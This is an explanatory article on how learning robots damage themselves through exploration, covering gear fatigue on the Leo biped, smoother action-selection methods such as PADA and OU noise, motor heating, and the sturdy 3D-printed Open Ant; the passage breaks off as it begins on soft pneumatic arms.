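# How robots explore and learn without damaging themselves

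## Why a robot that explores can damage itself

In robot learning, a robot learns movements from experience instead of having an engineer program them in advance. Much of that experience comes from trying movements whose outcome nobody has predicted. Some of these movements strain the gears, motors, cables and frame, and a few break something. Self-damage is physical harm that a robot's own actions cause to it. The damage can be sudden, as in a fall, or slow, as when a gear wears down. The term doesn't imply feeling or intent.

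### Learning by trial and error

Many of these robots use reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error based on a numerical score called the reward. At any moment the robot and its surroundings are in some state, which includes the robot's joint angles and speeds and the position of nearby objects. The robot takes an action, such as applying a torque (a turning force) at each joint. The state changes, and a formula calculates the reward from the result. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀, R₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

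Maximizing the discounted sum of rewards protects the robot only if the reward includes a penalty for damage, or if damage reduces future rewards soon enough to matter. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten actions a second, a reward one minute away counts for about a quarter of one percent as much as an immediate one, and rewards lost because a gear fails next week count for almost nothing.

A learner also has to explore, because a policy that always repeats the best action found so far may never find a better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, in which the learner picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the best one it has. Robots with continuous motor commands more often use exploration noise, a random amount added to each command. If each random amount is independent of the last, the motor jerks back and forth,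 and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) warns that such motion may damage the gearbox and actuators. Smoother noise helps, though it can take extra tuning.

### Three forms of self-exploration

Reinforcement learning usually serves a task, such as walking forward. In self-exploration, a robot chooses its own movements, without a teacher, for the more basic purpose of learning what its body can do. The motivation comes partly from infants. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) surveys work on the body schema, the internal representation of the body's structure and position, which babies build by moving and registering the sensations that follow.

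The crudest form of exploration is motor babbling, in which the robot sends random commands to its joints and records what happens. Juett and Kuipers (2019), in *Learning and Acting in Peripersonal Space*, used it on a Baxter, a real two-armed robot with a camera view of its workspace. The program stored each posture as a node in a graph, with the arm's joint angles and its camera image. A line joins two nodes only if the arm can safely move directly between them.

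Babbling scales badly because an arm with many joints has far more possible commands than a robot has time to try, and many of them produce the same result. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, compare it to learning ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions. They have the robot choose goals instead of motor commands. It picks a place for its hand to reach, attempts it, and corrects the attempt. In their experiments, this was often much faster than exploring the commands themselves. Learning the same amount from fewer movements should also reduce wear on a physical robot, although their aim was to speed up learning.

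The third form, artificial curiosity, determines where the robot explores next. The robot rewards itself for experiences that improve its predictions or differ from what it predicted. Baranes and Oudeyer prefer to reward progress, because a robot that goes wherever its predictions are worst can get stuck on things that nobody could predict. An earlier algorithm of this kind rates a region of movements by how quickly the prediction errors there are falling, and theirs rates goals by how quickly the robot is getting better at reaching them. Neither measure accounts for danger, and the unfamiliar regions that the robot explores can include the ends of its joint ranges and postures in which one limb presses on another.

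Suppose a learner controls a two-jointed arm by setting the torques directly. To hold the arm still, the torques must exactly cancel gravity at that posture. *Multi-Stage Goal Babbling for Learning Inverse Models Simultaneously*, by Rayyes, Kubus and Steil, examines this case with simulated arms. The learner explores by adding noise to its best estimate of the torques. Even if each torque is well within what its motor can deliver, there may be no permitted posture at which the two together balance gravity. If there is none, the arm accelerates until a joint hits its limit, which could damage a real robot that had no other protection. This also corrupts the training data, because the learner records those torques as the ones that hold the arm where it came to rest, when the end stop is holding it there.

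One remedy is to replace any inadmissible torque with the nearest admissible one before the arm moves. But someone has to specify the boundary between admissible and inadmissible torques beforehand, or the robot has to find it by hitting its limits. Rayyes and colleagues note that, in practice, engineers set a software limit that stops a joint before it reaches its mechanical limit.

### What the body's own sensors can detect

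A software limit works only as well as the sensor reading it relies on. Robots sense their own bodies (proprioception) with several kinds of sensors, some of which give earlier warning than others.

**Joint encoders** measure the angle of each joint, and a computer calculates the joint's speed from successive angles. They show when a joint is nearing its limit. They can also help detect collisions, since a joint that lags behind its commanded position has probably hit something. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) calls this method easy to implement because the encoders are already there. Encoders do not measure force or heat. Their readings can also be wrong, which makes every limit that depends on them wrong too. *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (2023) describes a learner that could move a joint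 freely up to 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) either side of centre, with an emergency stop at 0.35 radians. If the encoder reading no longer matched the joint's position, both boundaries would be in the wrong place and the hardware could be damaged. The paper recommends cutting the power, recalibrating and starting again.

**Torque and force sensors** measure load directly, so they can detect an overload before a part fails. A common arrangement is to mount one at the wrist and stop the arm when it detects an impact. This gives no warning before contact and is little help when the elbow hits a table. Many robots have no such sensors. *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) lists popular arms, hands and humanoids without them, and describes the standard industrial sensors as bulky, limited in robustness and prohibitively expensive.

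Motor current is the usual substitute because it rises with the motor's torque and most motor drives already measure it. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) uses only joint positions and currents to estimate how much of the current is due to outside forces, and treats an unexpected amount as a sign of collision. Overcoming gear friction also takes current, which makes light contacts hard to detect.

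Temperature sensors on a robot's motors are slow to show heat building up. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, calculated that an extra 10 watts of heating in one motor of a four-legged robot raises the motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but raises the temperature at which it eventually settles by roughly twenty degrees. The sensor's reading also lags slightly behind the motor's actual temperature. A motor that is still cool may therefore overheat later if the robot carries on as it is.

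**Inertial units** measure acceleration and rate of rotation, which software uses to estimate tilt. They provide the main warning of a fall and register the jolt of a hard landing. Their readings are noisy and drift over time. *Proprioceptive Invariant State Estimation for Humanoid Robots on Non-Inertial Ground* (2026) handles both problems by calibrating in advance and adjusting how much weight the software gives each sensor.

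**Artificial skin** is a covering of touch sensors that can show where on the body a contact is happening, which a single current or torque reading cannot do. It detects contact only on the parts it covers. *Intelligent Collision Management* describes a mobile robot whose force-sensing outer shell could not detect collisions against its wheels. Touch sensors are also often short-lived, and their readings tend to drift, so exploration can wear out the skin too.

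An engineer can only infer how much life a gear has left from rising friction, growing play in the joint or a count of past loads, because none of these instruments measures it.

### Sudden, gradual and thermal damage

Sudden damage comes from a single event, such as a fall or a collision with the robot's own body or a fixed object. On some robots, including the child-sized humanoid iCub, the cables that move the joints can also snap. Frank, Förster and Schmidhuber report in *Reflexive Collision Response with Virtual Skin* that a robot's collisions with itself or with fixed objects usually end in calibration problems, broken components or both, and that the repairs interrupt the experiment. Calibration problems are easy to miss because a robot keeps running after a knock shifts an encoder, but with misplaced limits.

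Damage can also build up gradually, with no single moment when it happens. Gear teeth fatigue as the load on them repeatedly reverses, feet wear down, and plastic parts crack from accumulated stress. This can still happen quickly. The gears of Leo, a small walking robot, lasted only minutes of trial and error. Wear also makes a learned policy less effective, because the body it was learned on slowly changes. *How to Train Your Robot* reports that the best policy from one grasping project lost 5% of its performance in as few as 800 grasps as a single robot's fingers degraded. In extreme cases, a learned walking policy stopped working within a few weeks.

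A robot can also damage its motors by overheating them. Heating in the motor windings grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat, which takes tens of minutes to escape from a compact leg. Ségas and colleagues point out that a gait can be efficient overall and still overheat the robot by loading one motor too heavily. Most robots have low-level protection against overheating. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) explains that this protection activates above a threshold temperature and affects the walking that follows. It saves the motor, but a leg that loses power in mid-stride may make the robot fall.

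### Why researchers still learn on hardware

The simplest way to avoid this damage is to train the robot in simulation, and most researchers do. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated falls damage no hardware, that researchers can repeat a trial exactly, and that a modern simulator runs thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time. Researchers then load the trained policy onto the physical robot, a step known as sim-to-real transfer.

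Simulators leave out some of the causes and warning signs of self-damage. The survey's list of omissions includes wear, heat, play in the gears and drift in inertial sensors. A policy may also exploit errors in the simulator. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) compared a small four-legged robot with its simulated twin. Some policies earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the feet rapidly, a gait that did not work on the real robot. They also ran policies of varying quality from the simulator on the robot. All of them walked, but their order changed. The best in simulation came sixth on the robot, so someone who picks a policy by its simulated score may well pick the wrong one.

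A better simulator can close part of the gap. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) left motor temperature out of training because standard simulators can't model heat flow. Ségas and colleagues included it, and their policy learned to spread heat across the joints, but they first had to fit a thermal model to two runs of more than four hours each on a real robot. Simulation can teach a robot to avoid kinds of damage that have already been measured and modelled. It helps much less with other kinds, and with changes that appear only once the robot is in use. For example, the Open Ant's feet ground fine dust out of its wooden floor, which altered its grip.

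So robots still learn on hardware, mostly in combination with other methods. *SLAC* (2025) first trains in simulation, with penalties for collisions, excessive force and abrupt commands, and only then lets the real robot learn. *ENPIRE* (2026) confines its robots to a fixed safe region, and leaving it counts as a failed attempt and triggers a reset. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot practised inserting a USB plug in three sessions of three hours each. Unsafe events still occurred, but there were 57.1% fewer than with SQRL, an earlier approach to safe learning.

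The main arguments against letting a physical robot explore are cost and labour, because hardware breaks and people have to repair it and put it back in place. *How to Train Your Robot* mentions two projects in which the researchers reset the experiment by hand after every trial and gave up after fewer than 1,000 trials because their backs began to hurt. Even research on safer training often stays in simulation for this reason. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces falls during learning, but only in simulation, and leaves work on a physical robot for later.

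### When a mistake cannot be undone

A robot that explores can damage itself because it learns that an action is bad by taking it, usually many times. A drone cannot survive thousands of crashes while it learns to avoid the ground. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls such mistakes irreparable, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving well afterwards. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows theoretically that, where destruction is possible, an agent that explores enough to guarantee near-optimal behaviour eventually in any environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated. A real robot explores far less thoroughly, so the result does not predict what will happen to it, but it does mean that something has to rule out certain actions before the robot tries them.

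Safe exploration is the attempt to gather the experience that learning needs while avoiding actions that would cause serious or irreversible harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that engineers can often program a robot to avoid such actions, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them in advance.

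Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give a more general definition of safety. Most exploration algorithms assume that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake, but a helicopter can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call an exploring policy δ-safe if, whenever someone halts the exploration, some return policy brings the robot back to its starting state with probability at least δ. With δ at 0.99, the helicopter could land with at least a 99% chance of safety whenever its operator recalled it.

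The return policy has to work despite what the robot does not yet know. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A way back certainly exists, but the trip is unsafe because the robot cannot tell which way to take. Determining whether any δ-safe policy exists is, in general, too hard to do efficiently, so the algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. This condition preserves the safety guarantee but also rules out some exploration that would have been safe.

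The definition works better for falls and crashes than for wear. A robot can return to its starting posture every time while still wearing down its gears. The definition covers that wear only if the robot's state includes the condition of the gears, which no sensor measures directly.

Harm to the robot is also distinct from harm to people and objects, though one collision can cause both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists human injury and equipment damage side by side, and defines a hazard as a condition that may cause harm and a risk as the likelihood and severity of that harm. Safeguards against one kind of harm may not prevent the other. *OopsieVerse* (2026) trains simulated robots with a penalty proportional to the damage they do to objects, which would do little to protect an arm that handles boxes gently but overheats its own shoulder. Protecting the robot can also conflict with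 protecting its surroundings. A robot balancing on a ball has to roll in the direction of a push to avoid falling over, even if a person or object is in the way. *How to Train Your Robot* uses the term self-persistence for a robot's ability to keep its full range of motion while it performs a task.

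## A walking robot whose gears wore out in minutes

Leo is a two-legged robot that Erik Schuitema designed at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands to learn to walk by reinforcement learning on its own hardware. A boom keeps it from falling sideways, and a single arm lets it stand up after a fall and try again. Schuitema planned for many falls. Foam pads protect the body, rubber bands under the feet soften each step, and elastic couplings between the motors and the legs absorb some of the shock.

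Leo could walk for more than eight hours without breaking when it used a controller that engineers had programmed. When it started from that controller's gait and improved on it by trial and error, something broke about every half hour. When it learned from scratch, its gearboxes lasted about five minutes. Learning a stable gait took about 5,000 falls, according to *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013), so a single set of gears would fail long before Leo learned to walk.

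Meijdam wanted to know whether a change to the learning software could make the gears last longer. Four years later, *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) compared nine ways of choosing actions on a simulated Leo. The method that wore the gears least also made the robot fall more often than ordinary exploration did.

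### Why reversing a motor wears out its gears

The last gear in the gearbox, an aluminium wheel with 45 teeth, was usually the part that failed. There is about 0.01 radians of play, just over half a degree, between its teeth and those of the gear that drives it. While the motor pushes in one direction, the teeth stay in contact. When the torque reverses, the motor speeds up without a load as it crosses the gap, and the teeth collide on their opposite faces. Engineers call this a backlash re-engagement.

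Meijdam calculated the peak load on the gear when its teeth meet after a reversal. The load peaks at T + √(T² + 2Tθk), where T is the torque the motor applies after the reversal, θ is the gap and k is the stiffness of the coupling to the leg. Without any gap, the peak would be twice the motor's torque. At Leo's hip, the full torque of about 2.5 newton metres produces a peak of nearly 6.

The learning software caused many such reversals. Thirty times a second, it picked one of seven evenly spaced voltages, from −10.7 to +10.7 volts, for each hip and for the knee of the swinging leg. Schuitema deliberately set the initial estimates of each action's value too high. This is a common way to speed up learning, because every action turns out worse than its estimate and the learner moves on to one it has not tried. On Leo, it also made the voltages jump almost at random.

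To predict when a gear would fail, Meijdam added up the fatigue from each reversal. Koryakovskiy and colleagues use the same measure:

J = Σ 1/(45 Nₖ)

The sum runs over every re-engagement k. Nₖ is the number of times a tooth could take the load from re-engagement k before failing, so that re-engagement uses up 1/Nₖ of one tooth's life. Dividing by 45 assumes the wear spreads evenly over the teeth. The gear fails when J reaches 1.

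Hard reversals shorten the gear's life far more than gentle ones. With Meijdam's values for the hip, the gear should survive about 1,500 reversals into full torque, or about 46,000 into a third of that torque. Software can therefore make the gear last longer by reversing the motor less often or with less torque.

### Rules for choosing the next action

All nine methods use the same learning algorithm, SARSA, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They differ in how they use those estimates. The greedy method always takes the action with the highest estimate. The ε-greedy method does the same but takes a random action about one time in twenty (ε = 0.05).

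Meijdam's own method, PADA (previous action-dependent action), lets the learner only keep the last voltage or raise or lower it by one step of 3.57 volts. The learner picks the best of these three options 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. Going from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other now takes six steps, or a fifth of a second.

A low-pass filter also smooths the motion by blending each command with the ones before it. But the voltage that reaches the motor then depends on earlier commands, which the learner's state does not include, so the same choice in the same state can have different results. PADA avoids this problem because the learner always picks the voltage the motor receives.

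Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) noise takes a different approach. It adds a random amount to every command, but each amount stays close to the last one:

nₖ = nₖ₋₁ + θ(μ − nₖ₋₁) + σgₖ

Here gₖ is a new random draw from a normal distribution, σ sets how far the noise moves at each step, and θ (a different quantity from the gap above) sets how strongly it returns to its average μ. Koryakovskiy and colleagues used θ = 0.001, σ = 0.02 and μ = 0, and multiplied the result by 10.7 volts. The noise is called time-correlated because, with these values, it typically changes by only 0.2 volts between commands, though it can drift by four or five volts over half a minute.

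The other methods loosen or combine these rules. Each method had 50 simulated runs, and each attempt within a run ended after 25 seconds or when Leo fell. The return is the total reward, which was higher for fast walking that used little energy.

| Method | How the learner picks an action | Fatigue J | Minutes to first gear failure | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Best action | 68.68 | 4.4 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
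| ε-greedy | Best action; 5% of the time, any action at random | 79.13 | 4.4 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| ε-PADA | Best action; 5% of the time, a random one within one step of the last | 55.47 | 4.4 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
| ε-OU | Best action; 5% of the time, with OU noise added | 63.24 | 4.4 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| AC-OU | Best action; 5% of the time, the last action plus noise and a pull towards zero | 49.73 | 4.4 | 2,348 | 1,951 |
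| OU | Best action, always with OU noise added | 58.27 | 5.2 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| PADA | Best or random action within one step of the last | 1.86 | 339 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | Best or random action within two steps of the last | 4.92 | 73 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU-PADA | Best action within one step of the last, always with OU noise added | 2.94 | 378 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

### Seventy-nine gears

A fatigue of 1 means one worn-out gear, and the simulation kept adding fatigue after each failure. The ε-greedy figure of 79 therefore means the gear would have needed replacing about 79 times during learning. With PADA, it would have needed replacing once, and the second gear would have been close to failing by the end. According to *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* (Koryakovskiy, 2018), a repair usually involves taking the broken leg apart, changing the motor's gearbox and recalibrating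 the encoder.

The figures vary a lot between runs. The 95% confidence interval for ε-greedy is 58 to 100 gears, and PADA's 339 minutes to the first failure could be anything from about 90 to 590. PADA and OU-PADA are too close to rank on that measure, but both last much longer than every method that lets the voltage jump freely.

Random exploration accounts for little of the wear. The greedy method, which adds no random actions, still used up 69 gears. ε-PADA, which makes only the random actions gentle, used up 55. Fatigue fell below 5 only when the rule also restricted the actions that the learner estimated to be best. Even after learning, with exploration switched off, the ε-greedy policy would have worn out a gear about every 12 minutes, because it had learned a gait that rapidly switched the voltage back and forth.

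PADA's return was moderately lower than that of ε-greedy, by about 14%, and was the lowest of the nine. In an earlier simulation of Leo, Meijdam had avoided most of this loss by using PADA for the first two hours and then lifting its restriction on actions. The predicted life of the gears rose from 6 minutes to almost 11 hours, and the final gait was about as good as with ordinary learning. PADA learned faster than the ordinary method on a real motor that had to swing up a pendulum.

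Koryakovskiy and colleagues make two slips in their 2017 paper. They write at one point that PADA "dramatically reduces" the mean time between failures, but their data show a large increase. They also say OU-PADA had almost as few falls as the greedy method, but their table gives OU-PADA more than six times as many.

### Sparing the gears or staying upright

PADA led to 44% more falls than ε-greedy and about two and a half times as many as the greedy method. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest this is because a robot that starts to tip over may need to reverse a motor immediately, but PADA makes it go through the voltages in between. They did not test this directly, but the results for PADA-2 support it. PADA-2 lets the voltage change by two steps at a time instead of one, which cut falls from 5,099 to 2,962 but raised fatigue from 1.86 to 4.92.

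PADA-2 is arguably the most useful result in the table, though the paper gives it little emphasis. Compared with ε-greedy, it reduced fatigue by 94%, had somewhat fewer falls and earned a similar return. A robot that now explores by ε-greedy could therefore reduce both kinds of damage by switching to PADA-2. Reducing falls and fatigue further brings the two goals into conflict. The methods with the fewest falls all used up about 50 gears or more, and those with the least fatigue fell more often.

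Which kind of damage matters more depends on the robot. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA, PADA-2 or OU-PADA for robots like Leo, which has soft aluminium gears and plenty of padding. They recommend the greedy method, ε-PADA, ε-OU or AC-OU for robots that are seriously damaged by falls, though a robot can also limit this damage by learning how to fall. Gear damage would matter less with hardened steel gears, which withstand reversals much better.

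OU noise produced by far the best walking but also by far the most falls, eight times as many as the greedy method. One likely reason is that the noise affects every command and pushes the same way for seconds at a time, so the robot has to walk against a constant disturbance. The gait also had long, high steps. The foot hit the ground at 0.87 metres per second, compared with 0.66 for ε-greedy, which is about 70% more kinetic energy for the same mass. The fatigue formula counts only changes in the sign of the torque, so it leaves out the impact of both footsteps and falls.

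Using the same noise sparingly, as ε-OU does, led to 41% fewer falls than ε-greedy, with no clear difference in fatigue or return. Koryakovskiy concludes in *Propositions accompanying the dissertation Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* that time-correlated action selection is safer than ε-greedy on a physical robot. That holds for ε-OU, but adding OU noise to every command led to more than four times as many falls as ε-greedy.

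The evidence that PADA increases falls comes mainly from this one simulation. In Meijdam's earlier simulation, with 15 runs per method, PADA and ordinary learning had fall rates too similar to tell apart.

### What happened to real gearboxes

Neither Meijdam nor Koryakovskiy and colleagues tested these methods on the real Leo, because they expected it to break. But Meijdam did wear out real gearboxes on a test bench. He attached a weight to the type of motor Leo uses, to match the inertia of Leo's leg, and sent the motor a random voltage twenty times a second. The three gearboxes he tested this way lasted 3.4 hours on average. His best prediction had been five minutes, so the formula was wrong by a factor of about 40.

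He then limited how much the voltage could change from one command to the next. Two more gearboxes each ran for about 17 hours before he stopped the tests. This is good evidence that smoother commands make real gears last at least five times as long, though it does not confirm the factor of 87 that the formula predicted. The random voltages had also heated the motor to about 75°C, close to the 80°C at which it overheats. With the smoother commands it ran at about 55°C, although its calculated average torque was almost the same.

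The bench tests also cast doubt on the usual explanation for Leo's five-minute failures. Meijdam used a higher voltage and a stiffer coupling than Leo's, which should have worn the gears out sooner, but they lasted for hours. He concluded that random motions contributed little to Leo's failures. Falls and footsteps may have caused more of the damage, or the bench may not have reproduced the conditions of learning from scratch. Koryakovskiy and colleagues nevertheless cite his thesis when they blame the failures on large and rapidly changing torques.

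The simulated time to first failure, 4.4 minutes, is close to the real robot's five minutes, but this may well be a coincidence. If the formula overstates wear in the simulation by the same factor of 40, the figure of 79 gears should be about two. The ranking of the methods by gear fatigue is more believable than the number of gears, since the same error affects every method. But if falls rather than fatigue broke Leo's gearboxes, PADA could have increased the damage, and only a test on the robot could show whether it would.

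### Smoother exploration after Leo

Koryakovskiy and colleagues thought reducing both kinds of damage would require a faster learning algorithm, since a robot that learns sooner has less time to break. In a dissertation a year later, Koryakovskiy was less sure of this. The dissertation describes an experiment on the real Leo in which a conventional controller, based on an approximate model of the robot, provided most of the control and the learner only corrected the controller's errors. Learning took a long time, but the experiment succeeded, largely because it put less strain on the hardware.

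In the dissertation, Koryakovskiy also taught a simulated Leo to balance before it learned to walk. This reduced falls by about 29% compared with starting on walking directly, although training took longer. Koryakovskiy recommends combining several measures. For example, PADA would protect the gears, balance training would make up for some of the extra falls, and a penalty in the reward would discourage the robot from bringing its feet down fast.

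*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) describes smoother noise for newer algorithms based on neural networks. The noise depends on the robot's state. The action is μ(s) + θz(s), where μ(s) is the policy's action in state s without noise, z(s) is a set of features that the policy network computes from s, and θ is now a set of random weights. The weights stay fixed for n steps before the software draws new ones. A robot's state usually changes gradually, so the noise does too. If n is 1, the noise jumps at every step as before. If n is too large, the robot keeps repeating the same variation and explores too little.

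To compare methods, Raffin and colleagues calculated a continuity cost, which is 100 times the average squared change between successive actions, with each change expressed as a fraction of the largest possible one. It is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps between its limits at every step. Redrawing the weights every eight steps gave a lower continuity cost than independent noise on all four simulated walking and running tasks, and a higher average return on three. With a simulated four-legged robot, for example, the continuity cost fell from 5.1 to 3.9 and the return rose slightly, from 3,394 to 3,459.

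OU noise was even smoother in these tests, but it earned a lower return than independent noise on all four tasks. On Leo, it had earned the highest return of any method. Its effect on learning evidently depends on the robot, the algorithm and the settings, so results from one robot don't reliably predict results on another.

Raffin and colleagues also ran into damage on a real robot while training a humanoid's flexible neck, which four motor-driven tendons pull into position. They had to stop the run with independent noise early because rapidly changing commands were making the tendons rub on their bearings and would have broken the tendons. They then trained one policy with a low-pass filter and another with state-dependent noise, for two hours each. Both policies could position the neck to within 3 millimetres and 3 degrees on average, but the one trained with the filter moved much more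 jerkily. The continuity cost is only a proxy for wear, though, and they did not measure how worn the tendons were after each run.

Pink noise falls between independent noise and slow drift. Its power is inversely proportional to frequency, so slow changes dominate but some quick ones remain. A robot that explores with it can push in one direction long enough to see what happens and still try occasional sudden corrections.

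All these kinds of noise smooth only the exploration. The results for Leo suggest that this isn't enough, because most of the simulated wear came from the actions the learner rated highest. An action-smoothness penalty lowers the reward whenever the command changes sharply, so the policy itself learns to move smoothly. Raffin and colleagues added a small one when they trained the neck. Unlike PADA, a penalty still allows sudden reversals, so a walking robot could make one to catch itself if avoiding the fall gained more reward than the penalty removed.

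## A robot built to survive its own exploration

Engineers can also let a robot make rough movements as it learns and build a body that withstands them. Lupu and colleagues did this with the Open Ant, a four-legged robot. They built it for researchers who usually work in simulation because real robots take so long to set up and repair. It copies the Ant, a simulated robot widely used to test learning algorithms, at a third of the size. The simulated Ant stands 75 cm tall but weighs only 0.9 kg, which would be hard to achieve with ordinary materials. The real one weighs 1.2 kg, and being heavier for its size makes it sturdier.

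Boney, Sainio and colleagues (2020) built an earlier physical version, *RealAnt*, from about $410 worth of materials because the robots available at the time were either very expensive or unable to withstand the strain of exploratory commands. It learned to walk from less than ten minutes of experience, but Lupu and colleagues point out that building it requires soldering.

### Strong motors and printed legs

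Each leg of the Open Ant has one motor at the hip and one at the knee. The motors are large for such a small robot and have metal gears. The joint limits and the shape of the legs prevent the robot from hitting itself, even when commands are random. Every command is a target angle within the permitted range.

The body and legs are 3D-printed and the other parts are standard products, so replacing a broken leg takes only a new print and a few screws. Assembling the whole robot takes two to five hours. The robot plugs into a wall socket, so it can train for hours without a battery change.

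Lupu and colleagues also chose a task that rarely needs a person to intervene. The robot walks back and forth inside a circle with a radius of 30 cm, and an overhead camera tracks its position. The reward at each step is

rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · uₜ

where pₜ is the robot's position and uₜ is an arrow of length 1 that gives the direction it should walk in. The reward is therefore the distance covered in that direction. When the robot leaves the circle, the arrow turns to point back at the centre, so nobody has to carry the robot to a starting line. It can even walk on its back if its knees can use their full range of 70 degrees either way.

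This reward does not account for falls, heat or strain. The motors can report their load and temperature, but the learner did not receive these readings in these experiments. The robot's body and the limits on its commands protected it.

### An hour of learning

Lupu and colleagues tested two very different algorithms, running five 80-minute trials of each. The first, SARSA(λ), extends the algorithm used on the simulated Leo by also giving earlier actions some credit for each reward. Every half second it chose one of eight ready-made leg movements, at random about a quarter of the time. The robot was walking within about an hour in all five trials, at 2 to 4 cm per second.

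That is far more random exploration than the 5% in the Leo simulations, but each random choice here is a smooth half-second movement instead of a sudden jump in voltage. The designers chose these movements to help the robot learn, but the smoother motion probably also put less strain on the gears.

The second algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), trains a neural network to choose the joint angles directly, about eight times a second. It adds a reward bonus for varied actions, which makes the robot explore. The researchers limited each knee to a 20-degree range and each hip to 45 degrees. These limits would have ruled out walking upside down, which needs the full knee range. By the end of every trial, the robot had a stable walk.

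SAC usually starts with a period of random actions to collect its first data. Lupu and colleagues cut this period from 5,000 steps (ten minutes) to 2,000 (four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot. The final performance was about the same, so the extra six minutes would have added risk for little benefit.

People still had to step in at times, mainly because the power and data cables caught on the legs. This happened more often with SAC, which also moved the robot around more.

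### What broke

Most of the damage happened during development. Repeated impacts wore holes in the feet, so the designers added rubbery plastic socks. A hip cover fractured under the stress of walking, and the leg housings cracked as stress built up in the printed plastic. The designers strengthened both. They also added ribs inside the leg after someone overloaded a leg by hand, and tightened the screws on the outer shell after it cracked. In one of the cheaper motors, the plastic gears wore down and excess thread-locking glue got inside.

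One leg broke during a learning trial, possibly because a missing screw had changed how the load was spread. The team repaired it within ten minutes and continued the trial. The paper attributes the break to SARSA(λ) in one place and to SAC in another.

The most misleading fault was electrical. The robot kept briefly losing its connection to its computer, which looked like a communication problem. The team found that the supply voltage dropped each time and traced this to a power plug that probably lost contact when the robot vibrated. They fixed it by wiring the power directly to the board's screw terminals.

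The five SARSA(λ) trials total almost seven hours of learning, interrupted once for a repair. Leo's gearboxes lasted far less time when it learned from scratch, but a two-legged robot and a four-legged one are too different for a fair comparison of their hardware.

### How much torque a knee needs

To choose the motors, Lupu and colleagues estimated the torque on a knee while the robot stands:

τ = (mg / n) L sin θ

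Here m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the number of legs on the ground, L is the distance from the knee to the foot and θ is the angle of the lower leg from the vertical. When the lower leg is vertical, the knee needs no torque because the foot is directly below the knee. The further the lower leg leans, the more torque the motor has to supply.

In the example, two legs carry the robot at 45 degrees, and L is 16 cm. The standard robot was compared with the Open Ant Lite, a cheaper version with plastic gears.

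| | Standard | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, without printed parts | about $2,200 | about $500 |
| Mass | 1.20 kg | 0.98 kg |
| Torque needed at the knee | 0.66 newton metres | 0.54 newton metres |
| Nominal torque of the motor | 0.82 newton metres | 0.28 newton metres |
| Maximum torque at 12 volts | 4.1 newton metres | 1.4 newton metres |
| Temperature at which the motor shuts down | 80°C | 72°C |

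The nominal torque is the most torque a motor can sustain without overheating. Both motors can briefly produce far more than the knee needs, so both robots can stand and walk. But the Lite's knee needs almost twice the torque its motor can sustain. Heating grows with the square of the torque, so holding that position produces nearly four times the heat the motor is rated for.

The standard motor has about a quarter more torque than it needs, a fairly small margin. By the same formula, the margin disappears if the legs lean at about 60 degrees or if one leg carries the whole weight. Either is harmless for a moment because the motor takes time to heat up. The formula leaves out the extra force of landing on a foot. The paper's parts list gives a different variant of the knee motor from the one in this calculation, so the margin on a robot built from that list may differ.

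A stress test supported the estimate. The researchers put a heavy load on each robot to keep its joints from moving, and commanded the motors to keep pushing down for an hour. One of the Lite's knee motors reached 72°C and shut down after about 30 minutes. The standard motors kept running, although their temperature spiked. Metal heat sinks then kept them below 80°C, but did little for the Lite, probably because its plastic motor housings trap heat.

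Nevertheless, the Lite also learned to walk with SAC in every trial. Its knees presumably had time to cool, since a walking robot keeps shifting its weight between its legs. These trials therefore don't show that a robot needs the larger motors to learn to walk in 80 minutes. The reasons for using them are longer training and the overheating warnings the Lite's knee motors repeatedly gave in earlier experiments.

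### Soft muscles and a hand that survives a hammer

A soft body can also withstand exploration. In *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*, Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2020) used an arm with four joints, each moved by a pair of pneumatic muscles, which are tubes that shorten as the air pressure inside them rises. A muscle can only pull, so the two in each pair pull in opposite directions.

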